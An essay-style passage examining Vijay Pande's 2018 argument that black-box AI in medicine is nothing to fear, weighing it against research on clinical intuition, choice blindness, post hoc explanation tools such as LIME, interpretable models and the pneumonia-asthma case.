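# Vijay Pande's defense of black-box AI in medicine

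## What Pande argued

Artificial intelligence (AI) helps doctors read scans, flag patients at risk and choose which drugs to test. Much of this software reaches its answers in ways that nobody, including its builders, can fully explain. People have long disagreed about whether that should worry patients. Vijay Pande, a Stanford chemist who had become a technology investor, made one of the plainer arguments that it should not. In *Artificial Intelligence’s ‘Black Box’ Is Nothing to Fear*, an opinion article for The New York Times, Pande (2018) argued that doctors cannot fully explain their own judgments either, so unexplained software brings nothing new into the clinic. A fall 2020 course on the ethics and governance of AI included the article among its readings.

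### Pande and his interests

Pande became known for Folding@home, a project he started at Stanford in 2000 that uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins fold. In *A Personal Update*, his farewell note to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Pande recalls arriving there in 2014 as a professor-in-residence, just after chairing biophysics at Stanford. He was a general partner a year later. Primack (2015) reported in *Software is now eating medicine*, for Fortune, that Pande would lead a new $200 million fund for companies that combine computer science with the life sciences.

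When the op-ed came out in January 2018, Pande's job was to invest in companies of the kind he was defending. He lists the insurer Devoted Health, the testing company Function Health, Insitro and Freenome among those he backed at a16z. Insitro uses machine learning to look for drugs, and its *Vijay Pande* page lists him as a board member. Two of the op-ed's four examples of medical AI at work (finding very early cancer from blood, and finding compounds that could extend healthy life) are the businesses of Freenome and BioAge Labs, and he has sat on both boards. These ties don't make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to examine his predictions about the technology closely.

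He has since left. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Pande had teamed up with another health care investor, Zack Werner, to form a venture firm, VZVC.

### Black boxes and neural networks

Pande guesses that the phrase "black box" comes from aircraft data recorders, which he notes are actually orange. In *Fear the Black Box*, a reply to Pande from the same year, the technologist Robin Berjon gives the engineers' meaning, which is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose inner workings are unknown. This meaning fits better, because investigators can read a flight recorder after a crash, while an engineer's black box contains nothing to read, or nothing a person can understand.

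Older AI programs followed rules that people had written, often after recording how experts thought through a problem, and a programmer could read those rules. A neural network has no such rules. To judge whether a photographed mole is cancerous, it turns the picture into numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and repeats similar arithmetic on the sums until it produces a single figure, such as 0.8 for "probably cancer". During training, the computer compares that figure with the right answer for thousands of labeled pictures, each time adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. A finished network may contain millions of weights. Anyone with the file can see them all, but a dermatologist could not learn from them what was wrong with the mole.

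Researchers faced the black-box problem long before the current AI boom. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* opens with Dean Pomerleau, who says he first struggled with it in 1991, when he was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon teaching a computer with a camera to steer a Humvee through city streets.

Opacity is the degree to which the real causes of a decision are hidden from the people who rely on it. It depends on the observer, so a diagnosis can be opaque to the patient but fairly clear to a second doctor. The definition applies to people as well as programs, which is essential because Pande's whole argument is a comparison between the two.

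### The op-ed, step by step

Pande was answering two texts from the year before. "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI", in MIT Technology Review, warned that nobody really knows how the most advanced algorithms work. A report by the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, recommended that public agencies in charge of criminal justice, health care, welfare and education avoid such technology. Pande attributes that advice to two worries, uncertainty about how the systems work and a lack of accountability. He spends the rest of his article on the first and hardly discusses who is responsible when software makes a wrong diagnosis.

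The article exists in more than one version. The firm posted Pande's *Why We Shouldn’t Fear AI in Healthcare* (2020) on its own site that July and credited the newspaper. The notes to his audio reading of it give a longer title ending "(in Healthcare and Everywhere)", so he meant the point to reach well beyond medicine. Two central passages, on divorce and on inspecting AI, are nearly the same in the newspaper and on the firm's site. The small differences in wording don't change the argument. For example, Pande wrote in 2018 that even "those in the relationship" can't fully explain a divorce, and in 2020 he changed the phrase to "those inside of it".

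In the 2020 text, Pande begins with a patient asking a doctor how she reached a diagnosis. He grants that she would share some of the data behind it, but he doesn't think she could say which studies she drew on, what her mentors had passed on to her, what she had absorbed from her own and her colleagues' cases, and how all of it combined into this one judgment. Part of her reasoning would be hunches, he argues, and even if she had followed none, nobody could rule out influences she was unaware of. This last point is the stronger one, since it would apply even to a doctor who sincerely believes she has given a complete account. Pande cites no psychological evidence on how far it is true of doctors.

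He continues that an AI could have based the diagnosis on everything on record about the patient, along with anonymous data from countless others. In the a16z version he calls this "a direct connection to the data" and contrasts it with intuition built on a small number of local patients. This may well be an advantage, but it has little to do with transparency. A program can draw on ten million records without showing which features of those records led to its answer. The passage instead supports the claim that AI will be more accurate, and a reader would want trial results as evidence for that.

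Pande then turns to cases outside medicine. People act on economic and weather forecasts without fully understanding them, and do much of science in the same way. A couple divorces and gives infidelity as the reason, yet another couple in a similar situation stays together. The stated reason may be true and still leave out most of what made the difference. It is a post hoc explanation, an account of a decision produced after the decision was made. Pande argues that people are good at producing such explanations but often don't know the underlying reasons for their decisions.

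Pande's examples are less alike than he suggests. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, so people can trust a forecast because of its track record, without understanding the atmosphere. A couple's explanation of their divorce has no such record, and no third party has to act on it. Diagnosis falls somewhere between the two. A doctor only sometimes learns that she was wrong, and the patient has to take the treatment either way.

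Up to this point, Pande has argued that minds are as opaque as machines. He now calls AI "the more transparent of intelligences", because unlike a mind it "can — and should — be interrogated and interpreted". He gives four reasons: engineers can audit and refine models, they can expose gaps in a network's knowledge, debugging tools "will inevitably be built", and brain-computer interfaces might one day augment human intelligence. He states his conclusion in the present tense, although only the first two were available in some form in 2018 and the other two were predictions.

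In the a16z version, Pande also suggests that critics might really be afraid of the human mind becoming the limiting factor as AI gets more powerful. He writes that "we'll basically need AI to understand AI". He expects a new kind of professional who manages a team of AI workers, much as airline pilots engage the autopilot to land in bad weather. Doctors would no longer "drive" the primary diagnosis. They would check that it was relevant and meaningful for the patient, and decide when to clarify it further or give a fuller narrative explanation.

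This is hard to reconcile with the point just before it. If people need a second AI to make sense of the first, the first is transparent mainly to other software, and the doctor who manages it relies on a report she may have no way to check. She would also be explaining to patients a decision she did not make. Pande does not address these problems. He concludes that the black box is "more of a feature, not a bug", since capturing and explaining what goes on inside it is easier than doing so for a mind. He adds that "None of this dismisses or ignores the need for AI oversight", but does not say who would do the overseeing or what they would look for.

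### The argument in premises

Pande never lays his reasoning out in order. Doing it for him takes four premises, the last of which he leaves unstated.

1. Doctors cannot fully explain their diagnoses.
2. Medicine rightly relies on those diagnoses anyway.
3. AI is no less transparent than a doctor, and is easier to inspect.
4. A standard that doctors fail should not count against AI.

Therefore, opacity is no reason to fear medical AI.

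Pande says little about Premise 2 beyond remarking that people decide "often very successfully" in areas they don't fully understand. Without this premise, the argument would equally support the conclusion that patients should demand better explanations from both doctors and AI, since both are opaque.

Berjon summarizes Pande's argument as saying that AI is no more of a black box than human intelligence, and that since people trust human intelligence, they have no reason to fear AI. He says this assumes that the two are opaque in the same way and that opacity alone determines whether to trust something, and he rejects both assumptions. Medicine, he says, expects doctors to retrace their reasoning in meaningful steps that someone else could reproduce, and when they make a mistake, a colleague can point to the step that went wrong. Nobody asks doctors to list the neurons that fired, but much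 of machine learning can offer little more than the software equivalent of such a list.

Pande's first unstated step bears on premise 3, and his second bears on premise 4. If trust in doctors rests partly on things other than explanation, such as their training or their liability for mistakes, then a program could be as opaque as a doctor without deserving the same trust.

Pande's conclusion is also narrower than the newspaper's headline. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that opacity is no reason for fear. A diagnostic program might still be inaccurate, or work badly for patients unlike those in its training data.

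Premise 3 combines two claims that need separate tests. The equal-opacity claim is that AI is no less transparent than a human decision-maker. The inspection claim is that AI is more transparent than a mind, because people can open it and test it. Either could be true without the other. If networks turned out to be as hard to decipher as brains, even after extensive probing, the equal-opacity claim would hold and the inspection claim would fail. If a laboratory could work out over several months why a network called a mole cancerous, but the doctor using it saw only the figure 0.8, the inspection claim would be true. Yet the patient might have learned more from a human dermatologist, who could at least point to the mole's ragged border. Inspection lowers opacity only if its findings reach the people who rely on the decision.

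The two claims also defend AI in different ways. The equal-opacity claim is that the machine is no worse than the doctor, so the same rule should apply to both. If the inspection claim were fully true, the comparison with doctors would hardly matter, because nobody needs to excuse a black box that people can already open. Pande also writes that AI "should" be interrogated and interpreted, a demand he does not make of doctors and thinks they could not meet. By that standard, a hospital using a network nobody has interrogated is falling short, whatever its doctors can or can't explain. That is hard to reconcile with premise 4.

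### What he said later

Pande returned to the subject twice in 2023. In May, *To Make a Real Difference in Health Care* (Pande, 2023), an essay for Time, linked to the op-ed and repeated, with one more hedge, its main claim that human decision-making is "arguably more opaque" than AI. He also repeated his claim that people can take an AI apart "piece by piece" but cannot do the same with a person.

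Most of the essay is about something else, and it treats intuition differently. The op-ed had described intuition as a weakness of doctors, formed from too few patients and too many anecdotes. By 2023 Pande wanted AI to acquire it. He observed that most of what a medical resident learns by watching a skilled surgeon isn't in any textbook. He therefore proposed "specialist" AIs that would learn biology and chemistry first and medicine afterward, and he wanted leading human specialists to wear sensors so that the software could learn from them. He was also less enthusiastic about the AI of the day, which he called "good at everything—but great at nothing" even though GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had beaten the passing score on the US medical licensing exam by 20 points.

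The second occasion was a podcast episode, Raising Health's *Interpretability and the AI "Clear Box" with Surya Ganguli* (2023), dated October 10. Ganguli is a Stanford researcher who studies how both brains and artificial networks learn. According to a16z's summary, he and Pande discussed how the black box "could someday become a 'clear box.'" A day later, Pande (2023) announced in *Surya Ganguli, Bio + Health Venture Partner* that Ganguli was joining the firm's health team.

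In 2023 Pande still held that people are more opaque than AI and that AI's black box, unlike theirs, can be opened. The main change was that he was less confident. He said "arguably" in 2023, where he had stated the claim flatly in 2018. The suggestion that AI could "someday" become a clear box also implies that it isn't one yet, although "someday" is the firm's word and may not be his.

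## How far a doctor's intuition resembles a neural network

Pande's first premise, that doctors cannot fully explain their diagnoses, is most plausible when they rely on clinical intuition, which is quick judgment based on experience, with steps they cannot fully state. A family doctor uses it when she sends a feverish toddler to the hospital because something seems wrong. The premise is much less plausible when she calculates a dose from the child's weight, since she can show the arithmetic.

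Whether a doctor can explain her decision to send a child to the hospital depends on what kind of explanation people want. They might want the causes of her decision, which could include the mother's tone of voice or a case the doctor missed last winter. They might want reasons that support it, such as the child's drowsiness and fast breathing, which justify the trip even if something else prompted it. Or they might want a record that a colleague can check, such as the breathing rate in the notes and a blood test result. Pande's doctor, who can't say how her mentors and past patients shaped her diagnosis, mainly fails to supply causes.

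### Explanations for choices nobody made

Psychologists have good evidence that people often don't know what caused their decisions. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13% of the 354 swapped trials. Including those who said in a later interview that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. People were no better at noticing the swap when the two faces looked less alike.

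The other participants explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had. A few described the face they had picked, for instance by mentioning a smile while holding the picture of a solemn woman, so some memory of the real choice survived. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap scored all of them for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no difference between those that did and those that didn't. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. The raters' result matters most for medicine because it suggests that a listener can't tell an accurate account of a decision from an invented one by how it sounds.

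The experiment shows that people can explain their choices fluently without knowing what caused them, but it doesn't show how often doctors do this. Participants chose between two strangers' faces, a choice with no right answer and no consequences. If a radiologist had just described a shadow on the left lung and someone handed her a scan with the shadow on the right, she would have much more information to help her notice the switch.

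*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives a closer example from a hospital. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition works. The article describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect a life-threatening infection before the baby's blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and drew out a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program.

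The nurses were right without knowing why, which supports Pande's premise. But patiently interviewing them revealed a good part of what they were responding to, which counts against his remark that nobody can take a person apart "piece by piece".

### The illusion of understanding doctors

Patients tend to overestimate how well they understand doctors. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested this in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, reported in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. In one, people rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm checks skin for cancer, tried to write out the steps, and then rated their understanding again. Trying to explain something usually shows people how little they know about it. Here it lowered their ratings more for the doctor than for the algorithm, so they had overestimated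 their understanding of the doctor more. In the later experiments, people's belief that they understood doctors better than algorithms made them less willing to use an algorithm.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found the same illusion in 2022 for medical scans, job interviews and the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Young (2022) reports in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* that they think people project their own way of deciding onto other people more than onto machines. Participants claimed to understand a radiologist less well after listing how they differed from the radiologist, but listing how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

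Both teams measured ordinary people's impressions, not what doctors can explain to one another. Their results give Pande limited support. If patients fear software partly because they wrongly think they can follow a doctor's reasoning, some of that fear rests on a mistake, but correcting the mistake would not make the software easier to understand.

Cadario and colleagues also tested a remedy by running two Google ads for a skin cancer app. One said the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and 3.3% of the people who saw it clicked. The other added that the algorithm compares the moles' shape, size and color with those of cancerous moles, and 6.4% clicked. Those few extra words explain almost nothing about how the network reaches its answer, so the second ad may have given people the same illusion of understanding about software that they already had about doctors.

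### The scholarly version of Pande's argument

A few months after the op-ed, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues at the University of Otago in New Zealand published a more careful form of the argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). They agree with Pande that hunches are "far from transparent" and that people invent reasons afterward, but they are mainly interested in what kind of explanation people should want.

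Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three levels of explanation for behavior. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, a physicist could describe the matter in her brain, and a neuroscientist could describe how its parts work together. Her friends would say that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. The friends are taking what Dennett called the intentional stance, which explains behavior by beliefs and desires. Their explanation leaves out nearly all the causes, but it is the one people find useful. Zerilli and colleagues argue that society has never asked a judge or an official for more than this, so it applies a double standard when it insists on seeing the inner workings of software. They cite a British parliamentary committee that wanted to delay the use of neural networks in some areas until someone could explain their decisions fully.

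Their conclusion is more modest than Pande's. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions and object only to demands for the wrong kind of explanation. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli judges an explanation by whether it tracks how the system behaves, a test that many explanations of software might fail.

The argument also fits some medical decisions better than others. Zerilli and colleagues write about practical reason, which justifies actions, and distinguish it from the kind that justifies beliefs. A few sentences about an 85-year-old's wishes and her chances may be enough to explain a decision about whether to operate on her. But whether she has a tumor is a question of fact, and a reason for believing she does is useful only if it makes that more likely.

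### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein adopt a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. A chess master has stored perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Doctors most resemble neural networks in this kind of recognition, because both learn from examples to sort new cases without a written rule. They differ in how many examples they need. A small child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them, while networks that classify pictures usually train on thousands or more.

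Such intuition becomes reliable only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict the outcome, and the person has had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Only some medical tasks meet both conditions. Doctors appear both on a list of professions with genuine expertise and on a list of those without it, because they are skilled at some tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein add that a doctor can't tell from her own confidence which kind of task she is facing, since a false hunch can feel as certain as a sound one.

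Feedback can also mislead both doctors and neural networks. An early 20th-century physician often sensed that a particular patient was about to develop typhoid. He would check by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. A network trained on that ward's records would have learned to make the same predictions.

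In the 2012 study *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues compared doctors' hunches with outcomes. Doctors in Flanders examined 3,890 children with acute illnesses. They recorded their clinical impression, based on the history and examination, and separately noted any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. Of the 3,369 children they judged not to be seriously ill, six later went into the hospital with a serious infection.

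The doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six children with a serious infection and about 44 children who turned out not to have one. A gut feeling was therefore about 25 times as common among children with a serious infection as among the others, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. A child's risk was about 1 in 23 when the doctor had a gut feeling, compared with about 1 in 560 overall. Because there were only six cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 8 and 82.

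These gut feelings could be partly explained. Doctors were more likely to have them when a child had convulsions, drowsiness, odd breathing or weight loss, and much more likely when a parent worried that this illness was unlike earlier ones. Surprisingly, experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings than their juniors, and theirs were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually absorb the same signs into their conscious assessment. If so, doctors can eventually state some of what began as intuition.

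Other studies have found gut feeling less useful. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a study of 8,394 children in England with coughs and other respiratory infections, found that a gut feeling predicted a hospital stay on its own, but not once the researchers took account of wheezing and of skin drawing in around the ribs. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever in a hospital emergency department, found that the feeling had limited value, especially when it came from a junior doctor. The English result suggests that the useful part of the hunch consisted of signs the doctor could have written down, which is a problem for anyone who thinks of intuition as a black box.

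Van den Bruel and colleagues want a hunch to trigger a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They don't recommend acting on the hunch alone, so a doctor following their advice would use it as a reason to look for a judgment that can be explained.

### Steps a colleague can check

Berjon asked for something close to this in his reply to Pande. He wanted steps that someone else could reproduce, and he thinks they matter most when the diagnosis is surprising. A doctor who reaches an unexpected conclusion has to give arguments that could persuade her colleagues, but when a network reaches one, they may not be able to tell whether it is "a flash of genius or a bug".

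Choice blindness suggests that the steps a doctor gives may not be how she really reached her conclusion, but her colleagues can still check her reasons. If she says the heart tracing shows a blockage, they can look at the tracing and see whether it supports her, whatever first made her suspicious. Berjon's point therefore holds as long as it concerns reasons and records. He goes too far when he says that the thought processes in health care are not black boxes at all, since the nurses' thinking was one until researchers spent time drawing it out.

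Premise 1 is therefore true of causes but often false of reasons, and so is the claim that doctors and networks are equally opaque. Neither a doctor nor a network that outputs only a number can fully explain what caused the answer. But the doctor can usually add an argument that others can criticize, while the network's users have only the number and whatever tests they order themselves.

### Acting on stated reasons

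The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that giving a reason for a decision affects how a person decides later. Someone who says she turned down a job applicant for lack of experience in effect commits herself to that standard, and colleagues will criticize her if she hires an equally inexperienced person the next day. So she tends to go by experience from then on, even if that wasn't why she rejected the first applicant. This makes her explanation a fairly good guide to her later decisions.

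Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When people saw the same pairs of faces again, those whose choice the experimenter had swapped kept picking the face they had defended instead of the one they had originally preferred. In a similar experiment, people rated a policy statement, and the researchers then made it look as if some of them had endorsed the opposite. Many did not notice and defended a view they had never held. Their opinions were still shifted a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

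Explanation software is usually a separate program that infers from the outside what a network might have relied on. Peters imagines a network that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation program lists age as the basis because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. That explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A judge who gave age as her reason would be under some pressure to go by age next time, but the program's explanation puts no such pressure on the network.

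The difference is real but less comforting than Peters suggests. The people in the follow-up experiments became predictable by adopting a preference that an experimenter had planted. Similarly, a doctor who commits to a bad reason could become consistently wrong. Her later consistency also doesn't help the patient who received the first, badly explained decision.

Peters also infers that people mostly live up to their reasons, since others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. In a clinic, such accusations may be rare only because nobody compares one patient's treatment with another's. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher built a simple statistical model of each clinician's habits, and the models were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians. The only plausible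 explanation Kahneman and Klein see is that the clinicians applied their own policies erratically. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's, and he knows of no study that directly compares how well explanations of human and machine decisions predict later ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that software is as transparent as people are, but he argues that it is opaque in a different way. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so their hidden processes are much the same from person to person, and people have had a long time to learn where those processes go wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. Hill's most dramatic example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would decide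 to do. His more practical example is that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an AI trained on their decisions might discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot.

Hill grants that doctors and neural networks are equally opaque, so his argument is about whether they deserve equal trust. He offers no data on how varied the mistakes of doctors and machines are, and the typhoid physician shows that doctors can go wrong in peculiar ways too. He also doesn't mention that every copy of a system is the same, even though different systems may vary greatly. If 300 hospitals use the same network, they share its blind spots, whereas 300 doctors will at least make some different mistakes. Still, Hill is right that long experience with doctors' mistakes is worth something. Hospitals ask for second opinions because they know that doctors become overconfident, and nobody can design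 a safeguard like that against an error they have never seen.

### Models that put their reasons into words

Berjon and Zerilli's group wrote in 2018, when a medical network typically produced a label or a number. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can now give a diagnosis along with several paragraphs of reasons. This removes much of Berjon's objection, because a doctor can check whether the patient has the symptoms cited and whether they point to the disease, as she would with a colleague's argument. Researchers have begun to test the separate question of whether those reasons describe what actually produced the answer.

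Peters's argument holds in a weaker form. A language model's earlier sentences are part of the input for its later ones, so a reason it has stated can influence the rest of the conversation. But stating the reason does not change the model's weights, and unless someone has added a memory, the reason is not carried over to the next patient's case. Peters also warns that people trust those who give reasons partly because they expect them to stand by those reasons, and that software can gain this trust without having earned it. A study in Nature Medicine gives the warning some support. Family doctors and lay people looked at pictures of skin lesions with various kinds of AI help, including explanations written by a language model. DHInsights (2026) reports that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations, because they can be too persuasive.

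Hill's objection is the least affected, because a model that writes like a doctor may still make mistakes no doctor would make, and its fluent prose could make them harder to notice.

| | Clinical intuition | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Training and practice with patients; some of it is reasoning that has become habit | Weights adjusted over very many examples |
| Access to causes | Poor, though careful interviews can recover some cues | Anyone with the file can see the weights, but they are very hard to interpret |
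| Reason-giving | Fluent and sometimes invented; tends to bind the doctor later | None from a network that gives only a figure; fluent from a language model, but with no lasting effect on it |
| Response to challenge | The doctor can argue, order a test or change her mind, and may remember the lesson | A simple classifier repeats its figure; a language model can revise its answer, usually only within the conversation |
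| Typical errors | Overconfidence, inconsistency between similar cases, lessons from misleading feedback | Less familiar mistakes, shared by every hospital that uses the same model |

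## Whether AI is easier to inspect than a doctor's mind

Part of the inspection claim is plainly true. A tester can read a network's weights. A tester can also take one patient's record, change the patient's age from 40 to 70, leave everything else the same and see how the output changes, then repeat this thousands of times with other changes. Nobody can do the same to a doctor, who would remember the patient, get tired and start guessing what the tester was after. The experiments can also be quick. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a tool that can query a program 5,000 times about a single case, which took under three seconds on a laptop with one common kind of program.

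### From numbers to understanding

Making sense of the weights is harder. There may be millions of them, and Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a person can handle at most nine things at once. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) distinguish inference opacity, where experts can't say why a given input leads to a given output, from training opacity, where they can't say how the training data produced the weights. Even showing a network the same examples in a different order during training can change the resulting model.

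Training opacity is a problem for Pande's claim that an AI diagnosis has "a direct connection to the data". The data shaped the model's weights, but nobody can trace a diagnosis back to the past patients whose data influenced it. His imagined doctor has the same trouble tracing her diagnoses to her old cases.

### Simple models and added explanations

One way around the problem is to replace black boxes with interpretable models, which are simple enough that a person can follow how they turn inputs into an output. Rudin gives the example of a three-rule model that predicts from age and past crimes whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program US courts use, but COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. A judge can read the three rules and object to any of them.

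A post hoc explanation leaves the black box in place and adds a second program to account for its answers. The tool that Ribeiro and colleagues built, called LIME, is a common choice. They illustrate it with a program that predicts flu:

1. LIME describes the patient in terms a doctor understands, such as "sneezing", "headache" and "no fatigue".
2. It makes thousands of variants of the patient by removing some of these features at random.
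3. It runs each variant through the black box and records the predicted probability of flu.
4. It counts a variant more heavily the more it resembles the real patient.
5. It fits a simple formula to the predictions, which adds up points for a handful of features.
6. It shows the doctor the points.

Let f(z) be the black box's prediction for variant z, g(z) the simple formula's prediction, and π(z) the variant's closeness to the real patient. LIME picks the g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with a limit on how many features g may use. If removing the headache lowers the predicted probability of flu by about 0.3 in variants close to the patient, headache gets about 0.3 points in favor of flu.

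LIME can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. It showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were in the atheism group.

But LIME describes the black box's behavior only near a single case, and if that behavior is irregular even there, there may be no simple formula that fits it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the explanations are themselves uncertain, as one would expect from a method that relies on random variants.

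### Whether an approximation is good enough

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which ones. It can also give the same answers as the black box while relying on different features, as in Peters's reoffending example.

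"Wrong" is too strong for a method that tries to describe only one case. An explanation can leave things out without being wrong about what it includes, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that complete faithfulness to the model is usually impossible. Rudin is more persuasive about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network. She shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, and they look essentially the same. A map like this could show a dermatologist that a mole's border influenced the network's diagnosis, but not how.

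She would rather use interpretable models from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) includes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and blood pressure, and she grants that interpretability is harder even to define for images.

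Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, share Rudin's low opinion of post hoc explanations but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They would often keep the accurate black box and do without the explanation, which gives doctors only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the software works. They also point out that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. But for decisions about fairness, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would accept a less accurate model so that everyone could see the rules.

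Hatherley and colleagues answered these critics in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal. They accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still help. In one experiment they cite, radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other research suggests that explanations help people predict how a program's output will change when its inputs do. Like Zerilli's group, Hatherley and colleagues add that people rely on experts' explanations even though those are also approximations.

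The evidence they review is mixed. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of models that had received no training, and in another, people working with AI did worse when they were given explanations. They still make a good case for using saliency maps where trials show a benefit, but it gives little support to the claim that AI is easier to inspect than a doctor's mind. An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the software works, and such an explanation doesn't make the software more transparent than a mind. If doctors' explanations are no more faithful, that supports the claim that AI and doctors are equally opaque.

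### The asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The researchers also tried a program that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

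The records did contain this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that acted on the rule might have sent home some of the people who most needed to be admitted.

The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were. So they chose a simpler, less accurate method.

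Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to build an interpretable model. It scores each of 46 features from that feature's own graph, then adds up those scores and the scores for ten pairs of features. It learned the asthma pattern too, but this time anyone could see the pattern on a graph and redraw it. Chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason.

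The model's transparency reduced its accuracy little, if at all. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model rated the one who died as the higher risk 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for random forests, a widely used black-box method.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Someone who suspected the problem could have found it in a neural network by adding asthma to patients' records and watching the predicted risk fall. Pande has this kind of questioning in mind, but the tester has to know which feature to change. She can try all 46 features in these records, but a photograph doesn't come with a list of features to try.

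Defenders of black boxes reply that the prediction was correct for the question the records could answer, which was how likely a patient was to die given the care hospitals normally provide. The mistake, in their view, would have been to use it to judge who would be in danger without that care. Treatment affected every patient's outcome, so redrawing the asthma graph fixes one obvious case and may leave many others. Readable graphs might even lead doctors to mistake associations for causes.

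This is a fair account of what went wrong, but the researchers found the problem because they could read the rule. On either interpretation, the "direct connection to the data" looks less impressive. The data recorded how patients fared after treatment, so it reflected doctors' decisions as well as the disease.

### Cues no doctor would use

Networks that read images can rely on stranger shortcuts. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes research by DeGrave and colleagues on networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some used the patient's position, or the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image. These details can differ between hospitals, so if most of the COVID images come from a few hospitals, a network can score well by recognizing the hospital and then fail elsewhere.

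Abgrall and colleagues also mention a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. That cue may be accurate for years and then stop working when visiting habits change.

DeGrave and colleagues found the X-ray shortcuts with post hoc tools, including saliency maps. This was a success for such tools, since a radiologist can see at once that a letter on the image is not a sign of disease. The tools may not always succeed, however, because Hatherley and colleagues cite a study suggesting that these explanations can miss irrelevant cues that nobody already suspects.

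### Tracing steps inside a language model

Researchers can now look at some of a network's internal steps directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The model's artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million units called features. Many of these features respond to one recognizable idea, such as Texas. The researchers mapped which features influenced which, then suppressed some in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the map predicted.

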